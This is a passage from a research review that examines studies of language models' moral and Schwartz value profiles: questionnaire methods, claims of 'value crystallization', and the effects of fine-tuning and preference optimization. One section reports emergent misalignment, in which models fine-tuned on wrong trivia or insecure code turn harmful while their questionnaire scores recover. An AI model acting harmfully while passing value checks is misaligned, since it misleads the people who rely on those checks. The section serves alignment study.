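Zhang and colleagues report how much the average scores shifted between the PVQ-40 and the stories. Subtracting the shifts from the story scores gives the average questionnaire profile of the ten models for six values:

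| Value | PVQ-40 | Conflict stories |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Conformity | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| Benevolence | 0.98 | 1.62 |
| Self-direction | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Tradition | −0.43 | 0.35 |
| Power | −1.75 | −2.13 |

Universalism is high and power is low in both the stories and the questionnaire. But conformity is well behind benevolence in the stories and ahead of it on the questionnaire. The instructions probably contribute to this, because Zhang and colleagues told the models to compare each portrait with their "operating principles and alignment directives". The conformity portraits describe people who follow rules and are always polite, and developers want assistants to behave that way.

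Other studies worded the question differently. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked which personality a chatbot's creators had wanted, and Segerer asked only how similar each person was. *Knowing But Not Doing* used one prompt that had the model answer as an individual reflecting on its internal state, and another about the values usually associated with its responses. A model could reasonably answer these questions differently even if its priorities had not changed.

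### Why security ranks high in some studies and not in others

Most of the 2023 chatbots scored below the human median on security, but it is among the top three values in *Value Portrait* and ranks first or joint first in four of the ten models from 2026. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because a model can score lower than people on security and still score higher on it than on most other values.

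The test items also affect how high security ranks. Security portraits in the PVQ-40 describe people who try hard not to get sick, like things clean and organized, and avoid anything that might endanger them. A chatbot has no body or home, so it has little reason to call such a person similar to itself. In *Value Portrait*, the chatbot instead rates advice for someone else's problem. Cautious advice may well appeal to security-minded people even when it never mentions safety, and Han and colleagues think post-training favours socially desirable responses like these.

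The conflict stories also seem to reward caution. Zhang and colleagues had the models play characters who argue against a value, such as a civil rights activist who opposes mass surveillance. Security still averaged 0.72 on the paper's scale, while the average for every other value fell to about zero or well below. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.65 on security when arguing against it, not far below its 1.98 without a role. GPT-4o apparently scores almost any careful argument as showing concern for safety.

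Human readers would probably have done the same. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's similarity ratings correlated with those of three students at .75, about as well as the students' ratings correlated with each other (.76). This shows that the raters share an impression of the text, but people who value security may not agree with the answer. Han and colleagues found poor labels in older datasets, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

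Security can therefore rank high in one study and low in another without contradiction, even for the same model. The same problem affects other values. *GYROval* describes the STONIC study, which compared models' value rankings on the PVQ-40 with the rankings in their free-text answers about concrete situations. The median correlation was 0.04, so a model's questionnaire ranking was almost no help in predicting the ranking in its answers.

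### Has the order changed between versions?

The 2023 study compares two generations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, under a single protocol. Both models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement and power. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on self-direction and lower on societal security. The size of these differences is hard to judge from *t* values.

Zhang and colleagues tested four more pairs. The changes below are differences between centred scores, calculated from the same figures as the large table:

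| Step | Change in order | Largest changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | benevolence overtakes universalism | tradition −0.2, benevolence +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | none | benevolence +0.2, power −0.2 |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max | security rises from fourth to second; conformity overtakes tradition | achievement +0.5, universalism −0.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 2.0-Lite | achievement overtakes stimulation; two ties disappear | achievement +0.5, conformity −0.2 |

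DeepSeek's order is the same in V3.2 and V4, even though they belong to different generations. The GPT and Qwen comparisons are each within one generation, so they are weaker tests of continuity. The newer Doubao model is a "Lite" version, so its higher achievement score may be due more to its size than to its age.

When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to make the stories urgent and forbid compromise, security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58, which is more than any value changed between two versions. The small changes between versions in the GPT and DeepSeek lines could be noise, and even the larger ones in Qwen and Doubao need to be replicated before they count as a shift in priorities.

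Any of three changes in method could explain why security appears to rise in the GPT line, from below the human median in GPT-4 to first place in GPT-5.2. The questions changed from portraits to stories, scores were compared with the model's own average instead of with people's scores, and GPT-4o supplied the ratings instead of the model being tested. Universalism's high rank in the GPT line is more credible because it appears in the 2023 questionnaire, in the stories and, as part of the self-transcendence group, in Segerer's results for GPT-4o.

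Findings about earlier models in a line often don't hold for later ones either. DeepSeek-R1 stood out for its low self-enhancement scores, but in the stories DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro score close to the ten-model average on power and achievement. Loewen-Colón counted Claude and DeepSeek among the rule-followers of February 2025, but in the 2026 stories both GPT models score higher on conformity than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or either DeepSeek model.

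## Are successive generations converging on one value profile?

The published figures don't show language models converging on one value profile. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) makes the strongest claim of convergence and is the largest study to follow model lines over time. It covers 106 models, including successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and concludes that models' values "crystallize" as the models become more capable. Its tables support only part of this conclusion, and its method of measuring Schwartz values has serious problems.

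The claim also combines several possible changes. One model's answers could become more consistent across prompts, or models could move further from the average person, without different models becoming more alike. Models would be converging on one profile only if they became more similar to each other, and the study has the least evidence for that change.

### From survey answers to ten values

The researchers used the World Values Survey rather than any of Schwartz's questionnaires. Since 1981, the survey has asked people in nearly 100 countries about topics including religion, migration, corruption and ethics. Its seventh wave has 259 core questions and representative samples of adults in 66 countries, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). The human baseline has about 95,000 respondents, nearly twice as many as in the 2023 chatbot study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues.

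The survey has no Schwartz scores, so the researchers constructed them:

1. They took 242 items and had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) decide by majority vote which of the ten values each item reflects.
2. They converted the answers to numbers between 0 and 1. "Very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0.
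3. For each value, they averaged the numbers for all its items. An item assigned to two values counts fully towards both.

The models answered the same items after reading a description of a situation. The situations varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank, with five levels of each, which gave 5⁴ = 625 situations and about 150,000 prompts per model. Each person is one point in a ten-dimensional space, and each model is a cloud of points, apparently one per situation.

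The main measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between a model's average scores *m* and the global human averages *h*:

distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₁₀ − *h*₁₀)²]

A distance of 1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.32 on each of the ten scales. The paper reports an average distance of 0.527 between humans.

To measure dispersion, the researchers reduced the ten dimensions to two with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar profiles close together. They fitted an ellipse to each model's cloud of points and used the ellipse's size as the measure. A small ellipse means the model's answers changed little from one background to the next. A model's spread isn't comparable to a country's, which shows how much its citizens disagree. One person who answered the survey 625 times would probably have a compact cloud too.

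### Value crystallization

The researchers use "value crystallization" to mean that training condenses the varied values in human writing into a compact, stable profile outside the normal human range. They report that the clouds become denser from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and from earlier to later Qwen and Llama models. They suggest this happens because a model can't store all of its training text and has to compress it into general rules, including rules for weighing considerations against each other, but they don't test this explanation.

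Of the 22 models in the main table, 20 are further than 0.527 from the human average. The researchers also compared models with national populations, using a distance that reflects both averages and spread. The largest distance between two human groups was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the country they resembled most. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in averages rather than in spread.

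This agrees with Kirgis's finding that newer models' moral judgments are further from people's. But many people are also far from the average. The researchers sorted the respondents into five clusters. The smallest contains 10.5% of them, and its centre is 0.691 from the global average, which is further than six of the 22 models are. The paper also says that models vary less than any national group, but by its own count this is true of only 11 of 21 models.

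### How much depends on GPT-2?

The GPT line should show crystallization most clearly, since the researchers call its consolidation the most pronounced. The table combines distances and dispersions from the main results with distances from the appendix's two-dimensional map. The two kinds of distance are on different scales.

| Model | Distance, ten dimensions | Dispersion | Distance on the map |
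|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | 4.818 |
| GPT-2 XL | – | – | 3.064 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | 0.099 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.138 | 0.095 | 4.728 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.116 | 5.275 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.066 | 0.065 | 5.032 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 0.080 | 4.823 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 | 3.876 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 6.723 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 4.834 |

The chat models show no steady trend. From GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the distance from people falls, rises and falls again, while dispersion rises, falls and rises again. GPT-5 has the highest dispersion of the six models, although crystallization predicts that it would have the lowest.

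The trend towards denser clouds therefore depends on starting with GPT-2. The paper gives no dispersion figure for GPT-2, so readers have to judge the change from plots. The difference in the plots may well be real, but GPT-2 is a small base model from 2019, while the later models are far larger and post-trained. The comparison can't separate the effect of a model's generation from those of size and post-training. Even with GPT-2 included, there is no trend in distance from the human average. On the map, GPT-2 is 4.818 away, GPT-5.2 is 4.834 away, and GPT-5.1 is much further.

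The map is also unreliable for this purpose. Of the five models with both kinds of distance, GPT-4o is the closest to people in ten dimensions but the furthest on the map, while GPT-4o mini is the furthest in ten dimensions but the second closest on the map. UMAP preserves near neighbours well, but it can distort longer distances and cluster sizes. Dispersion depends on the same map, so small differences in dispersion mean little.

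The more capable models don't have the most compact clouds either. The average dispersion is 0.159 for the closed commercial models and 0.110 for the smaller open ones. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the open models are scattered across the map because they have crystallized only partly. The closed-model average also leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which has the widest cloud in the table, and including it raises the average to 0.186.

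### Claude 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

If the leading models were converging, those from different companies should have similar profiles. The two Claude 4.6 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not:

| Model | Distance | Dispersion | Highest values | Closest human cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.453 | stimulation, achievement, conformity | Dynamic Challenger |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 | achievement, stimulation, conformity | Conventional Authority |
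| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 | universalism, hedonism, benevolence | Conventional Authority |

The Claude models are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their value profiles are less than half as far from people's, and their dispersion is more than three times as large. They share none of their top three values with Gemini.

The paper doesn't give distances between models, but we can calculate a minimum from their distances to the human average. If one model is 1.505 from the human average and another is 0.608 from it, the two must be at least 1.505 − 0.608 = 0.897 apart, even if they differ from the average in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore differ from each other by at least 1.7 times the average distance between humans.

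Two models can be equally far from the human average without resembling each other, because they can differ from it in opposite ways. The six GPT models are all at a distance of about 1 from that average, which doesn't by itself show that they are alike. Their shared top value, stimulation, is better evidence.

The researchers also point out that most leading models are closest to the same human cluster, the "Dynamic Challengers", who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Nine of the twelve closed models are closest to this cluster, but six of those nine are from OpenAI. Among the 16 models from other developers, including the open ones, only four are closest to it. Similarities among OpenAI's models could therefore be mistaken for convergence across the industry.

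*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found differences between developers. It examined dilemmas on which models disagreed and counted the values in their responses. Models from the same company generally had similar priorities. Claude models, for example, consistently emphasized ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Emphasis on business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity varied more between models, even within a company.

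### Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers compared base models with the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. They conclude that this training moved Qwen models almost directly towards people and early Llama models away from them, and that newer Llama models such as Llama 3.1 deviate less. The distances in their appendix, again measured on the map, don't fit this account:

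| Model | Base model's distance | Tuned model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 7.7 |

Across four generations of Qwen, tuning moved 9 of 18 models closer to human profiles and the other 9 further away. In the Qwen3 generation, the three larger models moved closer and the two smallest moved away, so size may matter more than the Qwen recipe. Among the Llama models, the two Llama 2 models barely moved, while Llama 3.1 8B moved the furthest away. In these data, tuning often changes a profile a great deal, but the direction differs even between sizes of the same generation.

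The evidence on reasoning is more consistent. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts moved 19 of 24 tuned Qwen and Llama models closer to the human average, compared with 16 of 26 base models. The starting point seems to matter, since all 16 tuned models that began more than 2.6 from the human average moved closer, but only three of the eight that began nearer did. Reasoning might make models' values more human or just make extreme answers more moderate.

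Averaged over the models, reasoning changed individual values only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. Reasoning also made the models' answers about 12% less sensitive to the background situations overall, though 13% more sensitive to those involving risk. Mixed reasoning modes are therefore a problem here too, as they are in Parikh's one-word test.

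The study's attempts to change values on purpose raise doubts about how rigid the supposed crystals are, because a prompt was usually enough to shift a value by an amount comparable to typical differences between countries. For each of the ten values in two small models, the researchers predicted the least demanding method that would produce a shift of that size: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or further pretraining. On new data, 14 of the 20 predictions were correct. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting "a prompt" would have been more accurate.

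### Do the scores measure Schwartz's values?

All these comparisons assume that the ten scores measure the values they are named after. The paper's own example of an item assignment makes this doubtful. All five language models assigned a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life to stimulation and conformity. Friendship has little to do with excitement or restraint and is much closer to benevolence. The researchers treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but it may only show that the five models make similar mistakes.

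The human baseline is also odd, because it ranks universalism first, power second and conformity third, whereas people usually put power last on Schwartz's portrait questionnaires. The baseline's 95,000 people are unlikely to have unusual priorities, so the power items probably measure something other than power.

Part of the problem is that survey questions differ in how easy they are to agree with. In a portrait questionnaire, every item has the same format, and Schwartz tested the items as measures of particular values. In the World Values Survey, a question to which nearly everyone answers "very important" raises the score of any value assigned to it. The researchers did not centre the scores, but centring would not have removed these differences between questions anyway.

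The researchers don't report how many items define each value, even in the appendix, but we can estimate this from their attempts to change the two small models. Every change in stimulation was a multiple of 0.125, and every change in power was close to a multiple of 0.167. Averaging two items would produce these steps if each stimulation item had five answer options and each power item had four. Stimulation once shifted by 1.000, the full length of the scale, which would be very unlikely if the score averaged dozens of items. Changes in universalism and tradition show no such steps, so those scores probably average more items. The friends item has four options, which doesn't fit the steps for stimulation, so it is unclear which items went into that score.

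If stimulation does rest on two questions, its first place in all six GPT models is weak evidence about their values. In the conflict stories of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, stimulation was among the three lowest values of both GPT models. Ye and colleagues summarize the earlier Schwartz studies as showing that models prefer self-transcendence and conservation and oppose power and achievement, but in this study achievement is Claude Opus 4.6's highest value.

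Another concern is that the scoring formula for models lets an item count for or against a value, while the formula for people has no negative items. This may be a mistake in the text, and checking the researchers' published code could settle it. If the researchers scored models and people differently, some of the distance between the two groups would be artificial, and the same error would affect every model.

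### Convergence on other measures

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes a separate claim of convergence that doesn't depend on Schwartz scores. The researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They then compared pairs of models and found that preferences were more similar between models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. The paper suggests that this is because their training data overlaps.

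This is more direct evidence of convergence because it compares models with each other and not with people. But it orders them by capability, not release date, and some of the effect may come from noise. The same paper reports that less capable models choose less consistently, and inconsistent choices make any two models look less alike:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

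Two models can seem to have converged when only their consistency has improved. Suppose their real preferences correlate at 0.9. The observed correlation will be 0.45 if both models have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.81 if both have a reliability of 0.9. Trhlik and colleagues question whether such preferences are a fixed property of a model, since the writing task changed them so much.

The World Values Survey is also useful without conversion to Schwartz scores. Researchers have long used some of its questions to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from valuing economic security to valuing personal freedom. The Economist put 25 leading models on this map in 2026. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most were in the secular, freedom-oriented corner, but Grok was more traditional than nearly all countries. DeepSeek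 R1 was almost identical to GPT-4o and far from its own successor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the secular scale. Models can therefore share a broad tendency even when one line changes considerably between generations. Anthropic also reports differences within its own line. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) reduces the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations to four scales, such as emotional warmth against rigour.

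The crystallization claim holds up in part. Many models' average answers to the World Values Survey are unusual for a person, and OpenAI's models seem to be unusual in similar ways. The claim that newer chat models are more compact or further from people does not hold for the GPT line. The names of the ten values are also too doubtful to establish what the models have in common. The researchers could test convergence with the data they already have by calculating the distance between every pair of chat models in the original ten dimensions and checking whether it shrinks with release date.

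## Which stage of training sets the profile?

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers probably has the most influence on a model's default positions, though most of the evidence comes from opinions on political topics rather than moral foundations or Schwartz scores. Base models already distinguish between moral concepts before fine-tuning, and preference optimization can change a model's positions a great deal if the preferred answers express different values from the rejected ones.

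A profile may stay much the same when a developer trains a new base model on its old example answers, and may change when the developer keeps the base model but replaces the answers.

### Moral concepts inside base models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven base models and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-30B and Mistral 7B. They studied the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. Their method had four steps:

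1. They expanded each category of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, including the social conventions, to about 200 scenarios. GPT-5 mini wrote the new ones and people checked them.
2. For each foundation, they averaged the activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for the social conventions. The result is a direction in the space of activations that represents the foundation.
3. They fed the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along that direction.
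4. They compared the posts about the foundation with other posts. A separation of 1 means that the two groups differ by about one standard deviation.

In all seven base models, every foundation had at least one layer where the posts about it lay further along its direction than the other posts did. The separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and were typically largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. Models therefore learn from ordinary text to tell the foundations apart, before any post-training. But the separation is weak. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, placed a post about a foundation ahead of a comparison post in only about 66% of random pairs, against 50% by chance. This figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the layer with the largest separation.

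Post-training sharpened some distinctions and blurred others. The separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the separation for purity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five separations fell. Separation doesn't measure how highly a model scores a foundation, so a model could easily recognize an appeal to authority and still rate authority as unimportant.

The directions also don't follow the division into individualizing and binding foundations. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14, while purity was well separated from the other foundations in 12. That separation may be one reason why results for purity often differ from those for loyalty and authority in the vignette studies.

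To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to each model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Theory predicts that shifting a model from authority towards care will raise its Schwartz scores for universalism and benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases. The models thus seem to use some of the same internal features to answer both questionnaires.

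Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral more responsive to these pushes and made the Qwen models less responsive. In the World Values Survey comparison of Qwen and Llama models, instruction tuning likewise did not move profiles in one consistent direction. Post-training covers many recipes, and its effects depend on the details of the recipe.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when models' positions changed during post-training. The study started with four base models, two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), and tested checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries.

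The models wrote five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. When two of them checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. They used two measures of change:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a training stage − its probability at the start

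drift time = steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level / all steps in the stage

"Close" here means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme.

When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so the change was essentially complete after 9% of training. That was the first checkpoint after the start, and the change may have been even faster, because Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of roughly 6,000.

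Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, had a different effect. Neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.01, while supportive answers rose by 0.15. The datasets differ in a similar way. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Many of the neutral WildChat examples were refusals.

Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach political positions. WildChat contains answers from GPT-3.5, and a late GPT-3 model wrote the answers in Alpaca. A new model trained on these answers can therefore pick up the older model's positions, even if a different company made the older model. This could keep a profile stable across generations without anyone intending it.

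Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports similar evidence from a commercial model line. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released versions. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating in a programming task and samples of real user prompts. The test didn't include a values questionnaire, and the researchers don't extend the finding to other model lines. They also attribute the behavior to pretraining and fine-tuning combined, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

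Removing a trait can be harder than adding one. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that deleting fine-tuning examples with an undesirable trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, often works surprisingly poorly. If moral priorities behave the same way, a developer could edit its example answers and still find the old profile in the next model.

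### Why preference optimization often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the language model directly on the pairs. SimPO (simple preference optimization) also does this, but without comparing the model to its starting version.

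The DPO formula helps to explain why a model's stance may not change:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected)) ] )

*p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose both answers support immigration, but the chosen one is better organized. The model can reduce the loss by writing better-organized answers, and nothing in the pair favors a different position on immigration.

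In both collections, the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization on such data causes little or no drift.

The paper's figures contain exceptions. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under SimPO and by 0.20 under PPO, and support for immigration rose by 0.18 under SimPO. All three changes are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the paper treats as an important effect. "Usually smaller than the effect of supervised fine-tuning" would be a more accurate summary than "minimal".

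### Widening the gap between the answers

To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the change, the researchers created pairs that clearly disagreed. Qwen2.5-72B wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat:

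| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |

DPO could therefore override much of what fine-tuning had established. On abortion, the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, almost the whole scale. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance that was rare before, but this fits the result for immigration and not the one for abortion.

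They attribute the differences between the algorithms to the formulas, and PPO does penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high as the others, so each training step could change the model much more. Some of DPO's apparent strength may come from that setting.

How well PPO preserved a model's values also depended on the starting point. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO that favored answers opposing climate action cut support for it by 0.41. The appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this condition, so at least one set must be a mistake. Even so, PPO may not always preserve a model's values.

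### From political stances to questionnaire scores

A model could become more supportive of immigration because it gives more weight to care or less to loyalty, or because its training examples happened to discuss immigration favourably, so a change in that stance does not by itself show a change in moral foundations. The same training mechanism probably applies to moral foundations, however. Example answers can set a default quickly, and preference data can change it only if the preferred answers differ consistently from the rejected ones in the relevant respect. If Kirgis is right that training for honesty makes models lenient about disloyalty, preference pairs that reward candour could lower loyalty scores without mentioning loyalty.

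*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of four base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the tuned version scored higher on a prosocial trait or value. This suggests that post-training contributes to the high self-transcendence scores of most chatbots, although the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization.

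Tuned models appear to give clearer profiles partly because they respond more strongly to recognizable value words. Song and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in a model's PVQ-40 ratings depended on which value an item measured. The average share rose from 42% in the base models to 61% in the tuned ones. A random grouping of the items would give about 23%. When they rewrote the items to make the values harder to recognize, the share was 45% both before and after tuning. The study compared only four pairs of models, so this difference is suggestive at best.

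Many developers now also train models to reason at length. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the open OLMo models. It reports that the type of post-training and the size of the model were both associated with the gap between a model's judgments of what people should do and its predictions of what they would do. The smaller models were OLMo 3 and the larger ones OLMo 3.1, so the apparent effect of size could be an effect of version.

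### Wrong trivia answers and insecure code

Even training on data with no obvious moral content can greatly change a model's moral profile. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, researchers took three sizes of GPT-4.1, all already trained as assistants, and fine-tuned them on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it.

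The table shows the full-size model's MFQ-2 scores, converted from the paper's scale of −0.5 to 0.5 to the usual 1 to 5. The conversion assumes that −0.5 corresponds to a rating of 5.

| Foundation | Before | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Equality | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
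| Proportionality | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Loyalty | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Care fell by three points after the wrong trivia and returned to the maximum after the correct trivia. The largest fall between successive versions in the MFQ-30 data was about two points, on a slightly longer scale, for purity between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. A few hundred examples can therefore change a score by more than a new version did.

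Equality and purity rose while the other foundations fell, so these changes don't look like a general loss of moral concern. The model reversed its earlier positions, and a simple explanation is that it had learned to give wrong answers and did the same on the questionnaire. The model trained on insecure code scored above 4 on every foundation, but it may just have agreed with nearly everything. The researchers did not include an attention check, so this is hard to rule out.

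The mini version scored between 2.6 and 2.8 on every foundation after the wrong trivia, so it hardly distinguished between them. The smallest version also recovered less well in the code experiment. Its care score fell from 4.2 to 3.8 after the insecure code and then to 3.7 after the secure code.

A questionnaire score can also return to normal while a model's answers remain far more harmful than before. Averaged over the three sizes, care fell from 4.7 to 2.4 after the wrong trivia, then rose to 4.9 after the correct trivia. The researchers also rated the harmfulness of the worst of ten answers to provocative prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. That rating rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the wrong trivia and fell only to 0.43 after the correct trivia.

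### Developers' stated values

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document might explain a change in a model's profile, but only if it affects training. Developers can use it to write example answers or to decide which of two answers is better. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model compares answers against written principles, and its judgements become preference data.

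The results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a new sentence about respecting legitimate authority should affect the model's profile if it changes many example answers, or if it makes the preferred answers more respectful of authority than the rejected ones. It would have little effect if the old answers already met the new standard.

A revision to a developer's document shortly before a change in scores is weak evidence that the revision caused the change, because so much else usually differs between generations. A developer can also revise its document to describe how its models already behave. A broad rule, such as one about honesty, could affect loyalty scores even though the document doesn't mention loyalty.

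Scores on the binding foundations fell between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two of them, authority and purity, also fell between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. Even if OpenAI had revised its Model Spec between the two GPT releases, the timing alone would not show that the revision lowered the scores. The revision could explain the falls in both model families only if it also influenced DeepSeek's training, for example through answers from OpenAI models.

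Stronger evidence would be if a developer revised what its document says about one foundation, and scores then changed only on that foundation and only in that developer's models. The best test would be to post-train two copies of one base model, one with the old document and one with the new, keeping everything else the same. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model, but outside researchers could try it with an open base model and the published texts.

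## Which human groups do the profiles resemble?

By default, recent models most resemble educated, secular and well-off people in rich Western countries. The evidence that they resemble political liberals is more mixed, and even the most similar group may not match a model closely.

A model *resembles* a group if its default profile is close to the group's average. It can *predict* a group if, when asked, it accurately estimates how members would answer. It can *imitate* a group if its answers match the group's when prompted to answer as a member. A model may do one of these without the others, just as an atheist may know how her devout grandmother would fill in a questionnaire but share few of her values.

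### How people differ

The best-known difference between human groups is political. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, by Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), compares models with 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. Subtracting one comparison from the other shows that, on a six-point agreement scale, conservatives scored 0.55 points lower than liberals on care and 0.67 lower on fairness, but 0.29 higher on loyalty, 0.82 higher on authority and 1.04 higher on purity.

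The MFQ-2 slightly changes the comparison because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left prioritize care and especially equality, conservatives consider all six foundations important, and both sides value proportionality.

These differences concern abstract principles. When Blumenau and Lauderdale asked British and American respondents to compare concrete moral violations in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, liberals and conservatives relied on much the same foundations. A model with a liberal questionnaire profile therefore won't necessarily judge particular acts differently than a conservative would.

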